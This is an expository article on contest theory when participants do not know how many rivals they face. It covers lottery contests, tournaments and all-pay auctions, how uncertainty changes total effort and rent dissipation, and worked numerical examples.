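# Uncertainty about how many rivals are competing in a contest

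## Contests, effort and what it means not to know the number of rivals

A contest is a competition in which all participants spend effort they do not get back, and usually only one wins the prize. The effort may be money, working hours, legal fees or the cost of raising an army. In *The theory of contests*, Corchón traces the formal study of contests to the economists Gordon Tullock and Anne Krueger, who from the late 1960s wrote about rent-seeking, which is spending that aims to capture a privilege, such as a monopoly licence, and produces nothing in itself. Economists have since applied contest theory to litigation, elections, sport, promotion inside firms, patents and war.

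In a research race, several firms look for the same drug, one gets the patent, and the others cannot recover what they spent on research. In a job search, every applicant puts hours into the application and the employer hires one. Companies that lobby a regulator for a single licence pay their lobbyists whether or not they win it. In an ordinary auction, by contrast, the losers pay nothing. Many real competitions mix the two kinds of payment. Lagerlöf (2017), in *Hybrid All-Pay and Winner-Pay Contests*, gives the example of cities that bid for the Olympic Games. A city loses what it spent on persuading committee members if its bid fails, but it pays for a promised stadium only if it wins. He shows that total spending in a mixed contest is always lower than in the same contest with only non-refundable effort, because the winner's further payment reduces the value of the prize. The models below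 leave out such promises, so they overestimate total spending in cases like the Olympics.

How much a participant should spend depends on how many others are spending too, which participants often do not know. Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2019), in *Information disclosure in contests with endogenous entry*, write that athletes and research firms are typically well aware of their competitors, while job applicants and lobbyists often are not. Jiao (2011), in *Essays on Contests Design with Stochastic Entry and Information Disclosure*, writes instead that a firm developing an innovation may not know how many other firms are pursuing the same idea. Both can be right, because a drug company knows which other companies exist in its industry but may well not know which of them are working on the same molecule. Contest theorists call the companies that might take part potential contestants, and those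 that do participants.

### Four models of a contest

In a lottery contest, a participant's chance of winning equals its share of total effort, which is the sum of the efforts of all who take part. If participant *i* spends xᵢ, its chance is

pᵢ = xᵢ / (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N).

The contest works like a raffle in which each unit of effort gives a contestant one ticket. Someone who puts in twice as much effort as their only rival has a two-in-three chance of winning.

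The lottery contest is the simplest Tullock contest. The general version raises each effort to a power *r* before taking shares, so that pᵢ = xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + … + x_Nʳ). The exponent measures how sharply the outcome responds to effort. At r = 0, two participants have even chances whatever their efforts. A participant who exerts twice as much effort as a single rival wins with probability 0.59 at r = 0.5, 0.67 at r = 1 (the lottery contest) and 0.80 at r = 2.

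As *r* grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the participant who exerts the most effort is certain to win and everyone's effort is used up whether or not they win. Identical participants have to randomize their effort, because a rival who could predict it would exert slightly more and win.

In a tournament, as Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen defined it in 1981, the prize goes to the participant with the highest output, which is effort plus luck. A participant can therefore lose to someone who made less effort but was luckier. The model fits promotion inside a firm, where the manager sees results but not hours worked, and it usually assumes that each additional unit of effort is harder to supply than the one before. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, writes all of these models as special cases of one formula. He also reports that laboratory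 subjects make less effort when luck has more influence on the result, as the theory predicts.

### Effort when everyone knows the number

The lottery contest has a short solution when participants know how many they are. Suppose N identical participants compete for a prize worth V. A unit of effort costs one unit of money, and each participant cares only about its average gain, an attitude that economists call risk neutrality. Take one participant, who spends x while the others together spend Y. Its expected gain is

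V · x/(x + Y) − x.

Spending slightly more raises its chance of winning at the rate Y/(x + Y)², and a win is worth V. The participant therefore goes on spending until the last unit brings in exactly what it costs:

V · Y/(x + Y)² = 1.

Since all participants are alike, look for a situation in which they all spend the same x and none of them can do better by changing its own spending alone. This is a Nash equilibrium, and Corchón proves that the contest has only one. In it Y = (N − 1)x and x + Y = Nx, so the condition becomes V(N − 1)/(N²x) = 1. Each participant spends

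x = V(N − 1)/N²,

and all of them together spend V(N − 1)/N. Each wins with probability 1/N, which leaves it with an average gain of V/N − V(N − 1)/N² = V/N².

| Participants (N) | Each spends | All together spend | Each gains on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.250V | 0.50V | 0.250V |
| 4 | 0.188V | 0.75V | 0.063V |
| 6 | 0.139V | 0.83V | 0.028V |

Individual effort falls as the number of rivals grows, and total effort rises. The same spending buys a smaller share of the raffle tickets, so each participant spends less, but the newcomers spend more in total than the others cut. Sheremeta calls the rise in total effort the size effect and cites four experimental studies that found it.

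A participant who knows it is alone wins without any effort. Individual effort rises to 0.25V when there is one rival, then falls gradually as more join. A participant who suspects it may be alone must choose one level of effort for both possibilities, having no rivals and having at least one.

Another reason "more competition" is a poor guide to effort is that a more aggressive rival increases a participant's effort only up to a point, then reduces it. With two participants and a prize worth V, the best reply to a rival who spends y is to spend √(Vy) − y. If the prize is worth 100, the best reply is 16 against a rival who spends 4, 25 against one who spends 25, 16 against one who spends 64, and nothing against one who spends 100.

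Rent dissipation is the share of the prize's value that participants use up in total effort. In the lottery contest it is (N − 1)/N, which is half the prize with two participants, five sixths with six, and nearly all of it with many. The share is smaller when effort has less influence on who wins. For exponents r up to 1, Corchón's general solution gives r(N − 1)/N, so four participants use up 37.5% of the prize at r = 0.5, compared with 75% in the lottery contest.

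All this takes N as given, but N can itself depend on the prize and on what contestants could earn elsewhere. If a would-be contestant can earn a sure return R by doing something else, entry continues until the average gain V/N² falls to R, which happens when N = √(V/R). A prize of 100 and an outside return of 4 attract five contestants. Anyone who knew V and R could work out N without seeing any rivals. N remains uncertain where entry depends on chance or on decisions that rivals keep private.

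### What a participant may not know

A participant may not know how many rivals it has, how strong they are, or how much progress they have made. Theorists treat these as separate problems.

Strength covers a rival's ability, cost of effort and valuation of the prize. Boosey and colleagues note that many studies of disclosure in contests are about strength and do not apply to contests between identical players. Jiao studies the number of contestants and their abilities in separate chapters and reaches different results. In an all-pay auction where only abilities are unknown, an organizer gets more expected effort by concealing them, as long as each contestant's marginal cost of effort is constant. No such general rule holds when the number of contestants is unknown. *Entry and disclosure in group contests* (2025) also treats the number of entrants and their valuations as separate pieces of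 information that an organizer might disclose.

The separation is not perfect, because a rival can be too weak to affect how the others behave. In a lottery contest, for example, two equal contestants may face a third with a higher cost per unit of effort. Under Corchón's condition for which contestants stay active, the third makes no effort if its cost per unit is at least double that of the others. The other two then behave as if it were absent, even if they know it is there. Models with an unknown number of contestants usually avoid this by making all contestants identical.

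In a contest with several stages, a firm may know that it has exactly one rival but not how far that rival has progressed, such as whether it already has a working prototype. Knowing this would change the firm's behaviour. In the multi-stage experiments that Sheremeta reviews, effort fell as one player's lead over the other grew.

In a contest with what theorists call population uncertainty, participants know how likely each number of competitors is, but not the actual number. In the most common version, each of M potential contestants takes part with probability q, independently of the rest. A participant knows that it is taking part, but not how many of the other M − 1 are. With M = 4 and q = 1/2, it has no rivals with probability 1/8, one with probability 3/8, two with probability 3/8 and three with probability 1/8.

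In *Optimal Prize Design in Parallel Rank-order Contests* (2025), contestants choose among several simultaneous contests without seeing where the others went, so the number of rivals in each follows the same kind of distribution as if a coin toss had decided who entered. Assuming that participants know the odds is demanding. A job applicant may have a sense of whether ten or two hundred people apply for such posts, but is unlikely to know the probability of each number in between.

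### Two comparisons that are easy to confuse

Whether uncertainty about the number of participants raises or lowers effort depends on the comparison. Suppose a lottery contest is equally likely to have two or six participants, and the participants are not told which. The average number is four.

In a similar contest where exactly four people take part and everyone knows it, total effort is 0.75V, as shown in the table above. *Population uncertainty in contests* (Myerson and Wärneryd, 2006) compares the two kinds of contest and finds that total effort is lower when the number of participants is uncertain, provided that at least one is certain to be there.

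An organizer could also keep the same draw between two and six participants but announce the result before they choose their effort. Announcing the number is called disclosure, and withholding it is called concealment. Under disclosure, two participants spend 0.50V in total and six spend 0.83V, for an average of 0.67V. Lim and Matros (2009), in *Contests with a stochastic number of players*, found that expected total effort in the lottery contest is the same under disclosure and concealment.

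These findings are consistent because they compare effort under concealment with different benchmarks. Effort is 0.75V when the number competing is known to be four, and 0.67V when the number varies around an average of four and is announced. Effort under concealment can be below 0.75V and still equal 0.67V. So a proof that uncertainty lowers effort relative to a known average is not a reason for an organizer to announce the number.

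The comparisons also serve different purposes. Comparing an uncertain number of rivals with a fixed number equal to its average helps to explain or predict spending, for example why lobbyists spend less than a model with a fixed number of lobbyists implies. Only the comparison of disclosure with concealment describes a choice that somebody can make, since no government can replace a random number of bidders with its average. A government can, however, publish or withhold the names of the bidders for a contract or the candidates for the presidency of a state university, two examples from Boosey and colleagues. Sunshine laws, which require governments to publish such information, commit a government to disclosure before it learns the number of bidders or candidates.

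### Who wants more effort

An organizer often profits from contestants' effort, as an employer does when several employees work hard for one promotion, so much of the theory of disclosure is about which rule maximizes expected total effort. But the sponsor of a research contest may care only about the best design, since the losing ones are of little use. In *Disclosure policies in research contests with stochastic entry*, Chen therefore takes the expected winning bid as the goal, and finds that disclosure can then matter even when it doesn't change expected total effort.

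Corchón points out that all contenders in any symmetric contest would be better off if it were abolished, since their effort only preserves the odds they started with. If four identical contestants drew lots for a prize worth V, each would have the same one-in-four chance as in the lottery contest and would keep an average of V/4. After competing, each keeps an average of only V/16.

Whether society benefits from the effort in a contest depends on what that effort does. Corchón argues that a planner who cared about social welfare would stop a fight over monopoly rights but might subsidize a research contest. Boosey and colleagues similarly count research as productive when its results spill over to others, and count lobbying and duplicated research as waste. They add that strong competitive incentives can also lead people to sabotage one another. In a military contest, the effort itself endangers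 people who have no share in the prize. In a research race, six firms together spend 0.83V where two would have spent 0.50V. Whether the extra third of the prize's value is well spent depends on whether the additional laboratories learn something new or repeat each other's experiments, and on how much the experiments can harm outsiders if they go wrong.

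## Why uncertainty about the number lowers total effort

Suppose the number of participants in a contest, K, is random with average μ. Myerson and Wärneryd proved that if there is certain to be at least one participant, expected total effort is strictly lower than in a contest known to have μ participants. Their theorem holds for any distribution of K, even one without an upper limit.

The reason is easiest to see in the lottery contest, because its equilibrium has a short formula. The example is again a contest equally likely to have two or six participants, so μ = 4. The numerical examples here and below are original calculations from published formulas.

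### What a participant learns from taking part

An outsider gives two participants and six participants a probability of 50% each, but someone who knows only that they are taking part should give them 25% and 75%. If there are 100 such contests, 50 with two participants and 50 with six, the small contests have 100 participants in total and the large ones have 300. Three in every four participants are therefore in a contest of six.

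If p(k) is the outsider's probability that there are k participants, a participant's own probability is

k · p(k) / μ.

*The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments* (Ryvkin and Drugov, 2020) follows Myerson and Wärneryd in deriving this from Bayes' rule. Suppose a random draw picks the participants from M potential contestants. If it picks k, each contestant is included with probability k/M. Being included is three times as likely in a draw of six as in a draw of two, so a participant must triple the odds it gives to six relative to two. Scaling the probabilities to add up to one cancels M and leaves μ as the divisor.

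Milchtaich's *Random-Player Games* gives an extreme example in which a game has either one player or a million, with equal probability. The odds that a player has company are a million to one, so it would be a mistake for the player to put the chance of being alone at 50%. Milchtaich traces this mistake to the standard way of modelling incomplete information, which assigns each player a belief in every possible state of the world, including states in which that player does not exist.

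The rule assumes that every potential contestant is equally likely to be drawn. An incumbent firm that always defends its licence learns nothing from its own presence and should keep its belief at 50:50, whereas a newcomer that only sometimes competes does learn something. The two would therefore hold different beliefs about the same contest and spend different amounts. The results below are for contestants who are equally likely to be drawn and equal in ability.

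### From beliefs to total effort

A participant chooses its effort much as it would with a known number of rivals, except that it has to average over the possible numbers. If everyone spends x, a little more effort against k − 1 rivals brings in V(k − 1)/(k²x) per unit. The participant weights these returns by its own odds and spends until the average return equals the cost of one. This gives

x = V × the average of (k − 1)/k², at the participant's odds.

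In the table for known numbers, each participant spends 0.250V when there are two participants and 0.139V when there are six. In the example, each participant therefore spends 0.25 × 0.250V + 0.75 × 0.139V, which is 0.167V. Four take part on average, so expected total effort is 0.667V, compared with 0.75V when the number is known to be four.

The general formula follows when k · p(k)/μ replaces the participant's odds. One k cancels, which leaves each participant spending V/μ times the outsider's average of (k − 1)/k. Multiplying by the average number of participants removes μ as well:

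expected total effort = V × the average of (K − 1)/K.

So expected total effort is the average of what known fields of each size would spend. In the example that is halfway between 0.50V and 0.833V. (It is also why announcing the number makes no difference to expected total effort in a lottery contest.)

The average of (K − 1)/K is lower than its value at the average, (μ − 1)/μ, because each additional participant adds less to total effort than the one before. The second adds 0.5V, the third 0.167V, and the fourth 0.083V. If the number falls from four to two, total effort drops by 0.25V, but if it rises from four to six, total effort increases by only 0.083V. An equal chance of two or six participants therefore gives an average total effort of 0.667V, which is 0.083V less than the 0.75V from four participants for certain. Mathematicians call a function with diminishing increments concave.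 By Jensen's inequality, the average of such a function is below its value at the average whenever there is any variation.

Contestants gain from spending less. One of them always wins, so a participant's chance of winning is one in four in both contests, but its average gain is 0.083V when the number is uncertain and 0.063V when it is known to be four. Where the effort is wasteful, society also gains from the reduction.

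This result depends on participants drawing the right inference from their own presence. If they all ignored that evidence and kept the outsider's odds of 50:50, each would spend 0.194V and the expected total would be 0.778V, which is more than the 0.75V spent when there are known to be four participants. This mistake alone would therefore reverse the theorem's prediction.

The effect also grows with the spread of K. In all four contests in this table, K averages four, and in the uncertain ones its two possible values are equally likely.

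| Number of participants | Participant's probability of the larger number | Each spends | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, known | – | 0.188V | 0.75V |
| 3 or 5 | 62.5% | 0.183V | 0.73V |
| 2 or 6 | 75% | 0.167V | 0.67V |
| 1 or 7 | 87.5% | 0.107V | 0.43V |

The last step, from two participants to one, is by far the largest because a lone participant has no one to compete against. If there are always at least two participants, expected total effort in a lottery contest is at least 0.50V, however widely their number varies. If there may be only one, expected total effort can fall almost to zero. For example, a contest that has one participant with probability 0.9 and 31 with probability 0.1 also has an average of four, but its expected total effort is only 0.097V.

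Ryvkin and Drugov prove more generally that if two distributions of the number of participants have the same average and never fall below two, the more dispersed one leads to less total effort. This holds both in the lottery contest and in tournaments where luck follows a bell curve. Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2019), in *Contests between groups of unknown size*, study contests between groups whose members do not know how many people are in each group when they invest. They find that if every group's size follows the same distribution, total investment is lower than it would be if every group were known to have the average size.

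### When it is possible that nobody takes part

The theorem holds only if there is always at least one participant. Without that condition, uncertainty can raise total effort. Suppose a contest is equally likely to have no participants or two, so that the average is one. Anyone who takes part knows there are two participants and spends 0.25V. Total effort is therefore 0.50V half the time and zero the other half, or 0.25V on average. If there were always exactly one participant, and that participant knew it, total effort would be zero.

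Jensen's inequality does not apply because total effort is not concave at small numbers of participants. Total effort is zero with no participants or one, and half the prize with two. An empty field lowers the average number of participants, but total effort is no lower than with one participant.

The possibility of an empty contest does less damage than this example suggests. An original derivation shows that uncertainty lowers expected total effort in the lottery contest whenever the average number is at least two, even if nobody may turn up. Draw the curve 1 − 1/k and the straight line that touches it at k = μ. The line is

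1 − 2/μ + k/μ².

The curve is concave, so total effort (as a share of V) lies on or below this line for every k of one or more. With no participants, total effort is zero and the line's height is 1 − 2/μ. If μ is at least two, this height is at least zero, so total effort never exceeds the line for any number of participants. Expected total effort is then at most the line's height at the average, 1 − 1/μ, which is the total effort when the number of participants is known to be μ. Expected total effort equals this amount only if the number is not random.

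The threshold cannot be lower than two, because for every average below two, a gamble between no participants and two produces more expected effort than the known-number formula gives. When the average is a whole number, uncertainty lowers total effort if the average is two or more. If the average is one, any chance of two or more participants raises total effort, because the benchmark is zero.

The threshold matters for the model that economists use most when there are many potential entrants. If many firms could each enter with a small, independent probability, the number that enter approximately follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k entrants is μᵏe^(−μ)/k!, where μ is the average number. There is always some chance that no firm enters, so Myerson and Wärneryd's condition fails. That chance is 13.5% when the average is two and 1.8% when it is four. The conclusion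 still holds if the average is at least two.

| Average number (Poisson) | Expected total | Total if that number is known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15V | 0 |
| 2 | 0.37V | 0.50V |
| 4 | 0.66V | 0.75V |

Contest theorists have proved the Poisson case for any contest in which returns to effort do not increase, not just the lottery contest, again provided that at least two participants are expected. Their proof uses a property that Myerson named environmental equivalence, which means that a participant's belief about how many rivals it has is identical to an outsider's belief about how many participants there are. Putting the Poisson probabilities into the rule k · p(k)/μ shows why. The participant's probability of a field of k becomes μ^(k−1)e^(−μ)/(k − 1)!, which is the outsider's probability of a field of k − 1. If the average is four, an outsider expects four participants and each participant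 expects four rivals.

Environmental equivalence holds because two effects cancel out. A participant takes up one place in the field, which leaves one fewer for rivals, but its presence is also evidence that the field is large. When the number of participants follows a Poisson distribution, this evidence shifts the distribution up by exactly one, which offsets the lost place. Milchtaich shows that no other distribution has this property. For example, when four potential contestants each take part with probability one half, an outsider expects two participants but a participant expects only 1.5 rivals. Environmental equivalence means that theorists need not work out a separate belief for participants, but the fall in effort does not depend on it, as the example with two or six participants shows.

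### Independent participation

In *Contests with a stochastic number of players*, Lim and Matros use the common model in which each of M potential contestants takes part independently with probability q. Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger (2018), in *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation*, reproduce their formula for individual effort, which for the lottery contest is V times the average of i/(i + 1)², where i is the number of rivals. With a pool of four it gives these values:

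| Probability of taking part | Average number | Each participant spends | Expected total | Total if that number is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.140V | 0.14V | 0 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.201V | 0.40V | 0.50V |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.208V | 0.62V | 0.67V |
| 1 | 4 | 0.188V | 0.75V | 0.75V |

Lim and Matros prove that, for any pool, expected total effort rises with q over its whole range. This is because total effort is an average of (K − 1)/K, which never falls as the field grows, and a higher q makes larger fields more likely.

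Individual effort, by contrast, first rises with q and then falls in any pool of more than two potential contestants. With four, it peaks at 0.210V when q is two thirds. At low q a participant is probably alone, so any effort is probably wasted. Raising q at first makes a close contest against one rival more likely, where extra effort most improves the chance of winning. Beyond the peak, raising q mostly replaces small fields with crowded ones, where extra effort improves that chance less. Ryvkin and Drugov attribute the rise entirely to the possibility of being alone, and find that if a participant always has at least one rival, individual effort falls throughout as q increases.

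When everyone in the pool is certain to compete, each additional contestant discourages the others. But if few are likely to compete, adding potential contestants can increase the effort of those who do, because they are less likely to face no rivals.

| Potential contestants | Each spends, if each is active with probability 0.1 | Each spends, if all are certain to be active |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.025V | 0.250V |
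| 4 | 0.067V | 0.188V |
| 10 | 0.145V | 0.090V |
| 20 | 0.186V | 0.048V |
| 40 | 0.167V | 0.024V |

If each potential contestant has a 10% chance of being active, increasing their number from two to twenty multiplies individual effort by more than seven. By forty, when four participate on average, crowding has started to reduce individual effort. These figures assume risk-neutral contestants, but effort can also rise and then fall when contestants dislike risk. A firm that hears that more companies are able to enter its field may therefore reasonably increase its effort. But if it already had at least one rival, it would cut back on learning that more companies had actually entered.

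This is consistent with the theorem, which adds uncertainty while holding the average number of contestants fixed. A larger pool at the same q raises that average, and individual effort increases because a contestant is less likely to be alone.

### When participants spend more than the prize is worth

Participants who do not know how many are competing cannot adjust their effort to the number. In the example with two or six, each spends 0.167V however many appear, so total effort is 0.33V if two appear and 1.00V if six do. With a wider spread, total effort can exceed the value of the prize. If two or eight participants are equally likely, each spends 0.1375V, and total effort is 1.1V when eight appear.

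Lim and Matros show that this over-dissipation after the fact is a normal feature of equilibrium in their model, not the result of an error. Each of the eight contestants has spent 0.1375V on a one-in-eight chance of winning, worth 0.125V, and would have spent 0.109V had it known there were eight. But there could have been only two contestants, and then the same effort would have given each an even chance. Before the number of contestants is drawn, expected total effort is 0.69V.

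Gu and colleagues point out that expected effort cannot exceed V in a Nash equilibrium, since a participant that expected to lose money could spend nothing instead. Earlier theorists attributed over-dissipation, in which total spending exceeds the prize, to contestants who randomize their effort and happen to choose high amounts at the same time. With an unknown number of participants, it occurs even though everyone chooses a definite level of effort, because the number who turn up is random. Over-dissipation in a single contest is therefore poor evidence that contestants were irrational, though spending that exceeded the prize on average over a long series of contests would be much better evidence.

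The ceiling assumes that contestants care only about their own gains. Gu and colleagues also consider a process like natural selection, which favours contestants who do better than their rivals, even when this reduces their own gains. Under this process, individual effort is M/(M − 1) times the Nash level for every probability of participation, where M is the size of the pool, so effort is a third higher in a pool of four. Average spending can then exceed the prize if participation is likely enough and the exponent r of the Tullock contest is above 1.

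### Does it explain how little lobbyists spend?

Myerson and Wärneryd suggest that their theorem may help to explain why empirical studies find much less spending on rent-seeking than other theories predict. Richard Posner proposed in 1975 that competition for a monopoly uses up its entire value, but Tullock later asked why lobbyists spend so little on privileges worth so much. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2020), in *Rent dissipation in share contests*, call this gap the Tullock paradox and list an uncertain number of contestants among the proposed explanations, along with risk aversion, differences in how contestants value the prize, and lobbying by groups.

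The suggestion works only if the shortfall is measured against a prediction based on the average number of lobbyists. Expected total effort under uncertainty equals the average of the total efforts expected when the number is known. In a lottery contest, a researcher who counted the lobbyists in each of many contests, applied the known-number formula to each count and averaged the results would therefore be right on average, and uncertainty would not explain any remaining shortfall. A researcher who put the *average* number of lobbyists into the formula would predict too much effort. The theorem corrects that mistake, which can be large when many contests have a single participant, but it does not show that lobbyists spend less because they don't know how many rivals they have.

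The size of the effect is also a problem. Every lottery contest with two or more participants contributes at least 0.50V to the average. If lobbyists on average spend 5% of what a privilege is worth, then no more than one contest in ten can have two or more participants. The other nine would have to be uncontested or have rivals who never spend anything. Many privileges may go to the only firm that asks, but then the lack of rivals explains the low spending, and it would explain it equally well if everyone knew there were no rivals.

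Lobbyists who don't know how many rivals they have each spend the same amount in small contests as in large ones. In the example, two participants together spend 0.33V, although the known-number formula predicts 0.50V, and six spend 1.00V, although it predicts 0.83V. If uncertainty is affecting spending, data on individual contests should therefore show less total spending than the formula predicts where few took part and more where many did. Spending below the prediction in contests of every size would point to some other cause.

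Spending can also be high when the number of rivals is uncertain. Kahana and Klunover (2016), in *Complete rent dissipation when the number of rent seekers is uncertain*, start from the same premise, that rent-seeking is usually hidden and participants are unsure how many rivals they have. They show that expected spending in a Tullock contest can still equal the full value of the prize, with every participant choosing a definite level of effort.

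The lottery contest cannot produce this result, because the average of (K − 1)/K is always below 1, but a contest in which effort is more decisive can. With exponent r, individual effort in this type of equilibrium is r times its lottery value. If there are again two or six participants and r = 1.5, each spends 0.25V, expected total effort is exactly V, and the average gain is zero. In an original numerical check, no participant could do better by spending more or less. With four known participants and the same exponent, no equilibrium of this kind exists, because each would spend more than its one-in-four chance is worth.

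In lobbying, then, much depends on how strongly money influences the decision. If it has little influence, spending is low whether or not lobbyists know how many they are. For example, four lobbyists who know their number use up only 7.5% of the prize when r = 0.1. If money has a great deal of influence, lobbyists can use up the whole prize even when they are unsure of their number. Economists often cannot observe lobbying expenditure, so they use the value of the privilege to measure what society loses in the fight over it. Kahana and Klunover conclude that complete dissipation under uncertainty makes this measure sound in more cases.

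Dickson and colleagues offer a different explanation, which doesn't depend on the number of contestants. They study contests that divide a prize among the contestants, and assume that each additional unit of the prize is worth less to its recipient than the last. Contestants then put in a lot of effort relative to small prizes and little relative to large ones. In one version of their model, where value grows with the square root of the amount received and costs are proportional to effort, making the prize 100 times as large cuts the share of it that contestants use up to a tenth of what it was. In a lottery contest with an uncertain number of participants, effort is proportional to the prize, so the share is the same for large and small prizes if the probability of each number of participants stays the same. Comparing large and small privileges that attract similar fields of contestants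 would help to tell the two explanations apart.

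## When the result weakens or reverses

Uncertainty lowers total effort in the lottery contest because each additional participant adds less to the total than the one before. In other contests, adding participants can raise total effort in equal steps, leave it unchanged or even lower it. The effect of uncertainty can then disappear or reverse.

### Luck with heavy tails

Ryvkin and Drugov study tournaments in which each player's output is effort plus luck. The prize is worth 1. Players draw their luck independently from the same distribution, where F(x) is the probability that luck is at most x and f(x) is the density at x. Effort e costs c(e), and each additional unit costs more than the last. The examples below use c(e) = e²/2, so the marginal cost of effort is e.

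When everyone makes the same effort, the luckiest participant wins. A little more effort then changes the result only for someone who would otherwise have lost narrowly to the luckiest rival. With k participants, the luckiest rival's luck has density (k − 1)F(x)^(k−2)f(x) at x, and the participant's own luck has density f(x) there. Multiplying the two and adding up over all x gives the density of a tie, which is also the marginal benefit of effort:

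b(k) = (k − 1) ∫ F(x)^(k−2) f(x)² dx.

Participants who know their number raise their effort until the next unit costs b(k). With the cost function above, each makes an effort of b(k) and all together make k·b(k). Participants who do not know their number average b(K) at their own odds, which are k·p(k)/μ as before. They therefore raise their effort until the next unit costs

(1/μ) × the average of K·b(K).

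If the number of competitors were known to be μ, the marginal cost of effort would be (1/μ) × μ·b(μ). By Jensen's inequality, uncertainty lowers effort if k·b(k) is concave and raises it if k·b(k) is convex. The cost function affects the size of the change but not its direction.

In the lottery contest k·b(k) is (k − 1)/k, which is concave. If luck is uniform, meaning that every value in some range is equally likely, b(k) is the same for any k of two or more. Then k·b(k) is a straight line and uncertainty has no effect. For a heavy-tailed case, take F(x) = 1 − 1/x for x of at least 1, so that one draw in a hundred exceeds 100. The density is 1/x², and substituting z = F(x) gives

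b(k) = (k − 1) ∫ z^(k−2) (1 − z)² dz = 2/(k(k + 1)),

where z runs from 0 to 1. Four participants who know their number each make an effort of 0.100. If there are two or six with equal probability, each makes an effort of 0.25 × 0.333 + 0.75 × 0.048 = 0.119. Uncertainty therefore raises effort by 19%.

The table gives total effort for these two kinds of luck and for exponential luck, which lies on the border between light and heavy tails. Each distribution is scaled so that total effort is 0.40 when the number of participants is known to be four.

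| Luck | 2, known | 4, known | 6, known | 2 or 6, unknown (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, range of width 10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Exponential, mean 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Heavy-tailed, F = 1 − 1/x | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.48 |

When luck has heavy tails, total effort falls as the number of participants grows. In a large field, the luckiest rival has usually had an extreme draw, and extreme draws lie so far apart that a little more effort rarely closes the gap, so effort matters mainly in small fields. Going from four participants to two adds 0.27 to total effort, while going from four to six removes only 0.11, so the possibility of a small field affects total effort more than the possibility of a large one.

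Ryvkin and Drugov prove the general version for contests that always have at least two participants. More uncertainty about the number of participants reduces total effort if the logarithm of the density of luck is concave, as it is for a bell curve, and increases it if the logarithm is convex, as it is for the Pareto distributions that economists use for incomes and city sizes. The increase requires at least two participants because a lone participant makes no effort, whatever the kind of luck. If the heavy-tailed tournament is equally likely to have one or seven participants, expected total effort is 0.125, less than a third of the 0.40 when there are known to be four.

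Many distributions fall into neither class. If luck is log-normal, meaning that its logarithm is normally distributed, total effort can rise with the number of participants and then fall towards zero. Total effort is positive, so it cannot fall towards zero and remain concave throughout. Uncertainty about the number of participants must therefore raise effort in some large contests, even if it lowers effort in small ones.

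These calculations also assume an equilibrium in which everyone makes the same definite effort, which exists only if there is enough luck relative to the prize. If heavy-tailed luck were only a tenth as large, four participants would each have to make an effort of 1, which costs 0.5, for a one-in-four chance of winning 1, and each would do better to make none. Ryvkin and Drugov give conditions that guarantee an equilibrium, but the example does not meet them. Costs would have to curve more than nine times as sharply with four known participants, and more than twelve times with two or six. An equilibrium can still exist when the conditions are not met, and a check made for this report shows that it does here. Each participant's expected gain is a concave function of its own effort in both contests, so 0.119 and 0.100 are valid.

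### Does research have heavy tails?

Ryvkin and Drugov cite research on innovation that finds heavy tails in the value, quality and financial returns of inventions, because a breakthrough is often the one success among many failed attempts. The effect may therefore reverse in a design competition, with entrants working harder because they do not know how many others have entered.

The evidence is indirect, though, because inventions also differ in value when some teams are more able or work harder, and only the variation due to luck belongs in f. The effect of uncertainty also depends on whether the prize goes to the best result or to the first. Suppose each laboratory's chance of making a discovery on any given day is proportional to its effort and does not depend on how long it has been searching. Its chance of making the discovery first is then its share of total effort, so the race is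 a lottery contest. In such a race, uncertainty about the number of rivals lowers effort however unequal the value of discoveries.

No one has tested the reversal directly either. In 2020 Ryvkin and Drugov knew of only one experiment that varied the shape of the distribution of luck. All three distributions it used had light tails, and total effort rose with the number of participants under each, as their theory predicts.

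### When the highest effort always wins

In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder always wins. *Auctions With a Random Number of Identical Bidders* (Haviv and Milchtaich, 2011) solves this auction for bidders who value the prize equally and do not know how many others are bidding. The bidders randomize their bids, and their average gain follows from a short argument.

No two bidders ever tie, because each could avoid a likely tie by bidding slightly more. The lowest bid therefore wins only if there are no rivals. That bid must be zero, since bidding zero would win just as often and cost nothing. A bidder who randomizes must expect the same gain from every bid it might make, so each bidder expects to gain V times the probability of having no rivals.

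At a participant's own odds, the probability of being alone is p(1)/μ. With μ participants on average, their expected gains add up to V·p(1). Somebody receives the prize whenever at least one person takes part, so the expected value handed out is V times the probability of at least one participant. Effort accounts for the difference:

expected total effort = V·P(K ≥ 1) − V·p(1) = V·P(K ≥ 2).

When two or more bidders know how many are competing, their total effort averages exactly V. Uncertainty therefore lowers expected total effort only if fewer than two might take part. If two and six bidders are equally likely, expected total effort is V, the same as with four. If one and seven are equally likely, it is 0.50V. If the number of bidders follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of four, it is 0.91V, compared with 0.66V in the lottery contest.

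Uncertainty about the number of bidders can still change total spending in individual contests. In the example with two or six bidders, each spends 0.25V on average in either case because it cannot adjust to the number. Two bidders therefore spend 0.50V in total on average and six spend 1.50V, whereas either group would spend V on average if it knew its size.

Haviv and Milchtaich also consider bidders who cannot spend more than a fixed budget w. Their solution implies that expected total effort is the smaller of μw and V·P(K ≥ 2). When w is small enough, every bidder spends the whole budget, and uncertainty makes no difference to expected total effort, even if a bidder may be alone.

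The formula assumes that every unit of effort costs the same. *Comparing all pay auctions under complete information* finds that total bids increase with the number of active bidders when costs are quadratic, meaning each additional unit costs more than the last, but not when unit costs are constant. A calculation made for this report shows that uncertainty about the number of bidders raises total effort under quadratic costs. If effort x costs x² and the prize is worth 1, total effort averages 1.60 when four bidders know their number and 1.75 when bidders don't know whether there are two or six of them. Total costs equal the value of the prize on average in both cases. But bidders who are unsure of the number vary their effort less from one draw to the next, and steadier effort produces more for the same total cost when unit costs rise.

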